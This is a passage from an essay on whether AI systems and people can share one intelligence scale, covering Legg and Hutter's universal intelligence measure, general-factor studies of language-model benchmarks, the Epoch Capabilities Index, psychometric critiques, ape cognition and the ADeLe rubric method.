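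The definition also bears on the disputes over Astra. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out computing resources. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An agent that differs from Ben Goertzel only in speed would therefore get the same score as him, unless the environment penalised delay. The definition only partly supports Joscha Bach's complaint that language models need too much reading. Its formula gives a higher score to an agent that learns quickly within an environment, but it doesn't count how much text went into building the agent beforehand.

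Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description of every environment. One could estimate it by testing agents in randomly generated environments, though Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward". The value for a human is unknown. Legg and Hutter wonder whether it might be fairly low compared with that of some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human eyes and ears, and most simple computable environments don't provide information of that kind.

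If that guess is right, a modest algorithm could exceed human intelligence on this scale and still be useless for nearly everything people do. This could be a discovery about humans or a reason to doubt the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) leans towards the second interpretation. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

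### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Any such machine can simulate any other, so changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but it can matter a great deal when ranking agents, because ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

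Suppose there are two agents and two environments, a maze and a card game. On the first machine, the maze's description is three bits shorter than the card game's, but on the second, the card game's is shorter.

| Environment | Weight, machine 1 | Weight, machine 2 | Reward to agent A | Reward to agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Card game | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

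On machine 1, A scores 0.114 and B scores 0.027. On machine 2 the scores are the other way round. Neither agent has changed.

Hutter himself later showed, with Leike, how much these scores can depend on the choice of machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, that a computer can follow, however foolish. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, a condition they call "hell". A suitable choice of machine gives this environment far more weight than all the others together, so an agent has to follow the foolish policy to maximize its expected reward. Any computable policy can therefore score as close as one likes to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score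 on the original machine, can score as close as one likes to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter saw part of the problem in 2007 and proposed allowing only simple reference machines, which would exclude one built around a particular foolish policy. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they found that the ranking of their own example agents was not very sensitive to the choice. But they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter still saw no answer in sight.

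The reply is convincing when one agent does better almost everywhere, as a general learner does compared with Deep Blue. It is weakest when the agents are good at different things, as people and current AI systems are. For them, choosing the machine is a more technical way of choosing *f*, the rule for combining abilities.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so dominance cannot replace weights in a comparison across all of them. Wherever two agents would act differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. No machine could therefore dominate a human, or even a coin-flipping program, in every possible environment. Claims of dominance make sense only for a limited set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

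### A general factor among language models

A common scale can be defended without a definition of intelligence. If AI systems that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as people do, then one number may summarise their abilities well, whatever the exact weight given to each. Several research groups have looked for a general factor by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as subtests.

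Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, ran one of the larger studies. The journal version uses March 2024 scores from a public leaderboard of 3,862 models. Many of these were near-copies, which would inflate the correlations between tests, so Ilić and Gignac cut the sample to 591. Each model had taken 12 tests, including school mathematics, history, law and medicine. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical batteries of human tests.

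A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the language models' scores. That figure is the average of the squared loadings, so a test with a loading of 0.9 enters the average as 81 per cent and one with a loading of 0.7 as 49 per cent. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent, so, taken at face value, the term "general intelligence" describes language models better than people.

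Some of the difference comes from the tests, which were longer and more reliable than human ones and so had fewer of the chance errors that weaken correlations. On the six tests with no more than 52 questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower abilities under the general factor, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They chose their final model after exploring the same data, and its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded their own limit of 0.08, though the other fit indices were good. They leave open whether the factor is intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill a model has picked up from training on similar material.

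In a later study of newer models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor. It explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They regard this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. The combined score on their own three tests, adapted from clinical psychology, correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, though across only ten models. One component of those tests, a set of pattern puzzles presented as images, correlated at just 0.09 with the same average. A very strong factor drawn from ten similar benchmarks can therefore omit an ability that psychologists consider central to human intelligence.

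In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Together the factors explained 82 per cent of the variance. BLOOM, a large open model, had one of the highest scores for language modelling but was about average in reasoning. The two strongest versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, were far ahead of all the other models in reasoning but only moderately good at language modelling. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, so a developer could move a model up one scale while moving it down another.

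The sample was very small for 27 tasks, and the model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 against a common standard of 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, gave much the same three factors. But the factors were positively correlated (0.22 to 0.51), which is compatible with a weaker general factor above them. The clearest departure from a single dimension was language modelling, which the two larger studies did not test separately. How general the factor looks therefore depends on which tasks are analysed.

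### Whether the factor is only size

Large language models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything. A general factor in their scores might therefore reflect little more than the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Similarly, in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, scores in reading, arithmetic and drawing would all correlate strongly, and much of the common factor would be age.

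In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tests this idea on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. A model's size predicted its score on that factor fairly well (R² = 0.474). Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and that the general ability in Ilić and Gignac's study probably is too.

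The thesis also contains reasons to doubt that conclusion. An R² of 0.474 leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained. Before any correction the 19 tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and after Kearns removed the effect of size they still correlated at 0.48. That is about the level psychologists find among human tests, where it counts as good evidence of a general factor. Size alone was also a poor guide to performance on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average squared error was 3.56, against 1.16 for Kearns's own model, which estimates several abilities and includes size as one influence on them. (A rival method that ignores size had an error of 1.47, and the difference between that and Kearns's model was not statistically significant.)

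The single dominant factor gave way to two large ones when Kearns transformed the scores, whether or not the analysis included model size. Kearns ran some of the analyses on raw percentages and others on transformed scores, in which a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as much as one from 73 to 88. With transformed scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the common variance without information about size, and 41, 36 and 14 per cent with it. The transformation did not change the order of the models on any task, but it did change the distances between their scores, which factor analysis depends on. If those distances are a matter of convention, then to some extent the number of factors is too.

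The factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with size, because size may be a cause of general ability in models, much as growing up is a cause of ability in children. Such a correlation would matter more for the comparison with people, who have no parameter count in the relevant sense. All these studies describe differences among models, and a factor found in one population may not apply to another.

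### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known working scale for AI systems comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field. No single benchmark can cover many years of models, because early models fail nearly all the questions on a hard one and recent models answer nearly all those on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

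$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Psychometricians use the same formula in item response theory, but for single test items rather than whole benchmarks.

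If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, it predicts 73 per cent for a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 88 per cent for a model two units above. Epoch observes only the scores, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that best fit those scores.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 88 per cent on a hard one. A third model has taken both, scoring 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 50 per cent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model is two units above the old one and the new model is two units above the third, so the new model is four units above the old one.

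In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Less than a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up with Fable. Epoch's index, like IQ, has a conventional zero and unit, so a score 3 per cent higher does not mean that Fable is 3 per cent more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Epoch first scored the older GPT-5 at 2.7 and, after changing the units, now scores it at 150 (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). The five-point lead is more informative when expressed as time. Epoch calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace five points take about four months.

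### Distances without a ruler

Lewis argues that there is "no good y-axis for AI capability" on a graph of progress over time. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has stalled, require at least an interval scale. Lewis maintains that every existing measure is of something related to capability, not capability itself, so a small change in the measure could correspond to a large change in capability, or the reverse.

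The argument applies to the Epoch index because the distances on it come from the choice of $\sigma$. Suppose we replace each capability $C$ with a new number, $C' = e^C$, and rewrite the formula as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(\ln C'_m - D_b)\big)$$

The predictions are exactly the same as before, but three successive models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 now have capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress that looked steady on the old scale looks explosive on the new one, and we couldn't use any benchmark result to determine which is right. Epoch's version is simpler and follows a long-standing convention in psychometrics, which makes it sensible to use but isn't evidence that capability itself grows in equal steps.

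Measures with natural units have a similar problem. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, this one update added more capability than all earlier work on AI. If it rises with the logarithm, the update was worth about 1.3 doublings, which is a good step but smaller than all earlier progress combined. Minutes may therefore not be a good unit of capability.

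Someone who accepts all of Lewis's argument can still say that Fable 5.2 exceeds GPT-6 Astra on the index, because changing $C$ to $e^C$ leaves the models in the same order. But they must give up "vastly exceeds" and claims about how fast the gap is growing, unless they mean a gap in something like months, money or tasks completed.

The order has a separate weakness. A single scale like Epoch's assumes that a more capable model will score higher on *every* benchmark, at least on average, because the slopes in the formula are positive and $\sigma$ always rises. Real models often break this pattern. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same theme, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems sorted into tiers. One model solves about 40 per cent of the problems in the first three tiers and 20 per cent of those in the hardest tier, while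 another solves 60 per cent and 5 per cent. The second solves more problems overall, but it isn't obviously better at mathematics. The essay expresses doubt that there is any true ranking between a mind with excellent logic and a poor memory and a mind with the opposite strengths.

When two models' scores cross like this, the index still ranks one above the other, but the order depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. If Epoch added a dozen coding benchmarks, a model unusually good at coding would probably rise. The effect should be small for models that are far apart, but it could change the order of models with close scores.

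Some evidence suggests that the Epoch index and METR's time horizons agree well on how they order models. In the comments on *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, the LessWrong copy of Lewis's essay, a reader cites a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures, and a reply accepts this as partial validation. If both measures follow roughly a bell curve, this correlation means that they will rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 82 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements will be between models of similar ability. However, the measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on software and reasoning tasks, where developers work hard to improve their models.

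### Putting people on the index

Epoch's scores place AI models relative to one another. In the formula, *m* could also be a person, so one could in principle calculate a human score and see whether 174 is above it. The calculation would need people who had taken many of the same benchmarks under defensibly comparable conditions.

Choosing which people to test would be difficult because many current benchmarks consist of questions for specialists, and no chemist is also an expert in law, topology and software engineering. An average adult would score near chance on several of these benchmarks, so the scores would be a poor measure of that person's ability. Combining a chemist's score in chemistry with a lawyer's score in law would describe a team of experts rather than any one person.

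Giving a person a score would also mean assuming that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for people as for models. Suppose that benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and that X has a difficulty of 0 and Y a difficulty of 3 for models. A model with a capability of 1.5 should score 82 per cent on X and 18 per cent on Y. A person who finds Y easy and X hard might score 18 per cent on X and 82 per cent on Y, and no capability value would predict those scores from the models' difficulties.

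| Benchmark | Difficulty for models | Model's score | Person's score | Person's capability, from this benchmark alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 82% | 18% | −1.5 |
| Y | 3 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |

The best single value for the person is 1.5, halfway between −1.5 and 4.5, so the person would tie with the model on the index. But a capability of 1.5 predicts that the person will do well on X and badly on Y, which is the reverse of what happened. The software would produce this score without an error message, and readers would have to look at the separate benchmarks to see that it doesn't match the person's results.

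This is differential item functioning at the level of whole benchmarks. Researchers could test for it in the usual way, by giving the same benchmarks to a few hundred people of widely varying ability, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the human answers alone, and comparing these with the values for models. If the values matched for most of the benchmarks, those benchmarks could serve as anchors for a common scale, and "Fable 5.2 exceeds the average engineer" would be an ordinary empirical claim with a margin of error. A few hundred people is a small sample by the standards of psychometrics, but having each of them answer thousands of difficult questions across dozens of benchmarks would be expensive.

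## The view that human tests do not measure machines

Placing people on Epoch's index would require evidence that the benchmarks work the same way on people as on models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, likewise, an AI system's score on a test written for humans is not evidence of the trait it measures in people until someone has shown that the test works the same way on AI systems. They compare the usual practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

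### Why a test belongs to a population

Sühr and colleagues explain the problem by describing how psychologists make a personality questionnaire. The psychologists start with a range of human behaviour and propose a few latent variables to summarise it, such as the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and open-mindedness. They write items meant to reflect those traits and give them to a sample of the intended test-takers, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. From the answers they estimate the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to each trait, then rewrite or drop the poor items and try again. A score from the finished test supports predictions about members of that population.

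This process can fail for an AI system in two ways. First, the system's answers may depend on the trait more weakly than people's do, or in a different way, so that the human loadings and intercepts don't apply to it. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. It also happens among people, which is why the SAT, an American college admission test, isn't given to small children. The second problem, construct mismatch, is more serious. The Big Five summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another, and language models may differ in entirely other ways. If so, the trait that the items are supposed to reflect would not exist in the models, and correcting the loadings would not help.

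Sühr and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, 100 times and treated the runs as 100 people. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance, and the item did not load strongly on any of the other four traits either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 items, so the analysis had to exclude them.

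This is weak evidence on its own. Repeated runs of one model differ because the software picks words partly at random, and there is no particular reason to expect that randomness to resemble the differences between 100 people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to treat each model as an individual, but that requires a representative sample of models, and nobody has established what such a sample would look like when so many models are variants of a few originals.

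A study by Meyer and colleagues, summarised in *GYROval* (2026), avoids the first problem by using 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Psychologists often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". People who agree more with one kind agree less with the other, and the correlations in the human samples were between −0.69 and −0.82. The correlations among the models were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, or habits of answering unrelated to an item's content, accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models.

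These results are a good reason to distrust the questionnaires, but they don't show that people and machines have no scale in common. A robot arm has no pulse, but it has a weight, which a bathroom scale can measure just as it measures a person's. Whether intelligence is more like pulse or weight depends partly on how we define it. A machine may have no intelligence if the word means whatever goes on in a human brain during a reasoning task, but it can have intelligence without any particular organ if the word means the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter propose. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the similar point that such definitions allow a mind to be radically non-human and still comparable with ours in reasoning, planning or learning.

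Human tests are sometimes suitable for machines. To find out how closely a model imitates human thought, it makes sense to give it the experiments that psychologists use on people, and *CogGym* (2026) sets out to do this on a large scale. A model succeeds at this by behaving as people do, mistakes included, so its success does not measure whether it is more able than they are.

### From personality to ability

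Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so a model can easily get a humanlike result. A model might pick "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, for every item. If half of each trait's items are reverse-scored, those 4s count as 2s and the model averages 3 on every trait. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have an ordinary personality. Sühr and colleagues rightly regard such a match as poor evidence. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face tests they would probably fail if they were false.

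The same strategy on a mathematics exam would score no better than guessing. A high mark on difficult new problems is hard to get without being able to solve problems, so the objection from response habits is much weaker against tests of ability. How far that ability extends is still uncertain. A person who does well on an exam can usually use the same skills elsewhere, but a machine might have only the skills the exam tests, or it might have seen many similar questions in training.

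Sühr and colleagues extend their argument to benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a gain of 10 percentage points in law cancels a loss of 58 points in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's total by training it on legal questions, and Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call the result an increase in general intelligence. They conclude that one can't take measurement invariance for granted even between two language models. The example is a good argument against treating the total as a measure of intelligence, though a human exam with the same mix of questions would have the same fault.

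Some evidence goes against this view. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applied standard validity checks to the answers of four older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. The checks included whether items for the same construct agree with one another and whether items for different constructs remain distinct. LLaMA-2 failed the first check, but the models otherwise passed, and in both families the newer model did better. Human constructs may therefore fit models better as the models improve. But a model can pass these checks even if its loadings and intercepts differ from the human ones, so passing doesn't show that people and models are on the same scale.

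A score can also be useful without measuring a human trait. Suppose a firm tries 200 AI systems as bookkeepers and finds that those with higher marks in a human accountancy exam make fewer errors in its accounts. It can then choose among new systems by their marks, whatever the exam measures in them. But it needs data from AI systems, not from people, to predict how many errors a system will make. If human accountants with a mark of 80 make one error in every hundred entries, AI systems with the same mark might make four.

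Language models' results on the American bar exam attracted wide attention, and Sühr and colleagues fear that reports of such results encourage misplaced trust. They mention a federal judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. Examiners have had little need to test whether candidates make up precedents, since people who know enough law to pass very rarely do. The exam works for humans partly because of many unwritten regularities like this one, any of which may not hold for a machine.

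Sühr and colleagues discuss an alternative view, Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks as a driver of progress. Hardt argues that benchmarks rank models reliably even if the scores mean little. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues re-created the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the accuracy of individual models changed considerably, but the models' ranking did not. Later studies found similarly stable rankings under many other conditions.

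Sühr and colleagues agree that this makes benchmarks valuable for comparing models, but they reply that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and that in some other studies the results on the original and new test sets were unrelated or inversely related. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats a group of people on one task may lose to them on the next. This is a sound objection to generalising from one task, but it leaves open what happens across many. If a model kept beating the same people on new versions of a hundred varied tasks, the lack of a theoretical guarantee would matter much less.

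Sühr and colleagues instead want tests designed for AI, based on traits that distinguish AI systems, though some of these traits might overlap with human ones. Sühr's group adopts a definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Meeting that standard can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and establishing the difference took decades of experiments. Researchers who study AI have an advantage because they can alter a model's training data or instructions and see whether the scores change as their theory predicts.

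### Differences between people

Borsboom's work also raises a doubt about what a general factor is, even in humans. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that factor models support the claim that, across a population, differences between people in the latent variable cause differences in their scores. They argue that the models don't support treating intelligence as a force at work inside one person, as people do when they say that Einstein would not have arrived at E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

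Borsboom and colleagues ask the reader to imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out a few rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A full account of how he got the answer would mention perception, memory and insight, but it would not include intelligence as a further step. The concept of intelligence is meant to explain why Einstein solves more of these problems than another person, John.

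With height, a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelves as a taller person. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and in some familiar cases the two kinds of change have different effects. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more.

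A statistical model can fit a group's test scores well without matching the mental structure of most people in the group. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which every simulated person had a different mental structure. One person's scores varied over time along a single factor, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, although most of the individuals had some other structure.

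The human general factor describes differences among people, not AI systems. Language models also have a strong general factor, but the two factors may have different causes, perhaps education and biology in people and size and training in models.

One can still compare a person and a machine on a set of reasoning problems, but the human general factor does not justify extending the result to abilities outside the test. Among horses, those that win over one mile may also tend to be good at jumping fences, because fitness helps with both. A race between a horse and a car would show which is faster, but the car's victory would be no evidence that it can jump, since the connection between speed and jumping holds among horses.

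A difference in inner workings does not by itself disqualify a machine. Borsboom and colleagues point out that two equally intelligent people may fail the same test item for different reasons, one because he has trouble remembering patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining rotations. Psychologists still place both on one scale. If such differences are acceptable among people, the objection to including machines has to be that their scores relate to one another and to other performance differently than people's scores do, which researchers can check.

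Weinberger disputed the restriction to differences between people in 2015, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each person. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, a general factor would have to correspond to something at work in each person, and researchers could look for the same thing in a machine. But a factor analysis of test scores would not be enough to find it in a person or a machine.

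### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, even roughly. They share Legg and Hutter's understanding of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a range of environments, but not the view that it can be given a number. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. Leike and Hutter's proof that the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking supports this argument.

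They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". Intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. They call AI "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far above ours with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. They reject the usual sequence from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence because a system could become extremely capable without ever resembling a human overall.

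On this view, a bizarre failure is weak evidence against high ability. The formula behind the Epoch index, applied to single items, shows why. With a slope of 1, a test-taker whose ability is five units above an item's difficulty should fail it about once in 150 attempts. An examiner therefore has good reason to suspect that a person who fails such an item is less able than they seemed. But the item's difficulty is estimated from human answers. If the item is five units harder for a machine of the same ability, the machine will fail it half the time, however well it does on everything else.

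Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the point to image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs label a photograph as something entirely different by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics such as Gary Marcus took this as a sign that the programs' grasp of concepts was superficial. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't regard optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence. Similarly, if Toby Walsh is right in his wager about the eight-year-old, Astra does not match people at everything, but it might still be highly intelligent.

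High scores call for the same caution. Performance on IQ-style puzzles may correlate with wider abilities, but psychologists have established this correlation only in humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this gives them human-level general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about single tasks or a small range of them, so a long list of failures in many areas would still count against a system. They also write that a single scale loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* different abilities are weakly correlated. Among the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied, one benchmark score was a fairly good guide to the others. But scores on the pattern puzzles used by Haznitrama and colleagues were almost unrelated to standard benchmark scores, which is the kind of weak correlation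 Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. How much a test result indicates about other abilities therefore depends on the ability tested.

A comparison can hold even when the choice of weights is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The system that scored 9 and 2 on two abilities has a higher weighted average than the person who scored 5 on both whenever the first ability gets more than three sevenths of the weight. If every defensible weighting gives that ability at least half, the system is ahead under all of them, and nobody has to decide which one is correct. Disagreement about the weights matters only if some defensible weightings put the system ahead and others don't.

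### Chimpanzees and children

Psychologists have already tried to fit a model of human abilities to another species. In *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019) reanalysed the scores of 86 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, including using tools, remembering where food was hidden and following a gaze. Their model came from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, visual-spatial processing and acquired knowledge.

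The human model fitted fairly well at first. A version with a general factor above four broad abilities had a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.03, while a general factor alone fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.60. When the same chimpanzees repeated the tasks more than two years later, general, spatial and social factors reappeared, but the reasoning factors did not. Kaufman and colleagues judged the loadings on the recurring factors equal on both occasions, although the overall fit was poor. In a second group of 106 chimpanzees, the software could not find a solution for most of the models.

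Small samples and unreliable tasks may explain this. For a typical task, the correlation between a chimpanzee's first and second scores was only 0.24, which means much of the variation was noise. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that tests for apes and humans seem to measure similar constructs. The newer *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) gives that idea less support. The researchers gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species over a year and a half. With further data from the same animals, they found that nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with one another, but social tasks correlated neither with these nor with each other. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that the clusters one would expect from a human perspective were missing (*Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*).

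Kaufman and colleagues also compared the 106 chimpanzees with 105 children aged two and a half who had taken the same battery. Again they could not get the factor models to work, so they tested whether all the variances and covariances were equal in the two groups. They were not, mainly because scores on the social tasks varied more in one group than in the other. Measurement invariance allows one group to vary more in an ability than another, so unequal covariances are compatible with a common scale.

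Equal covariances would not have shown which species was more able either, because comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. This condition is hard to meet with apes. Some tasks in Bohn's study require an ape to follow a human experimenter's attention, and an ape that fails may be bad at following attention or only bad at reading another species. A child taking such a test has a human examiner, so the ape would be at a disadvantage even if its abilities had exactly the same structure as the child's.

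Bohn notes that nobody has built assessment tools specifically for great apes. Such tools could be fairer to apes and reveal more about how apes differ from one another, but they would not show how apes compare with people unless they were also used on people. The AI-specific tests that Sühr and colleagues propose have the same limitation.

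## The view that only separate abilities can be compared

Researchers can also build a scale from the tasks themselves. If they can rate how much logic or chemistry a question requires, without looking at who gets it right, they can place a person or a program by the level of question it can handle. This compares each ability separately and gives no overall total. The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

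### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Each is a written guide to rating how much of one ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and most of these follow the stages of schooling, from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. Of the last two, one rates how unusual a question is, because a model can answer a familiar question from memory. The other rates how long a question takes, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, although they need no more mathematical ability.

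In the Sally–Anne test, a puzzle about false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on final ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the ability.

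The list of abilities comes largely from human psychology, but Zhou and colleagues kept abilities that they thought would be informative about both humans and AI systems. They left out working memory and processing speed because these reveal little about AI systems. The list may therefore be less open than it seems to Sühr's objection that human traits need not exist in machines. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) accept that every such list is "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand it.

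### From ratings to abilities

To profile a system, the researchers give it all the questions and plot its success rate against demand, one ability at a time. For each ability they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure on a chemistry question is less likely to be a failure of arithmetic. They then fit an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - l)}}$$

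Here *l* is the level of demand, *a* is the steepness of the curve, and $\theta$ is the system's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower that score to below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3.

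The formula is almost the same as the one behind the Epoch index, but the difficulty comes from the rubric rather than from many models' scores. A system can therefore be placed using only its own answers, and testing more models doesn't change its position. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with factor analysis, whose results depend on the sample of models. Burnell's group and Ilić and Gignac found different numbers of factors in studies only months apart.

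The method is less reliable for the strongest models because no question has a rating above 5. Zhou and colleagues extend the curve past that level by adding an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and they give it half the total weight in the fit. This point has little effect on the ability score of a model that fails most level-5 questions, but it heavily affects the score of a model that passes most of them.

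### Predicting success on new questions

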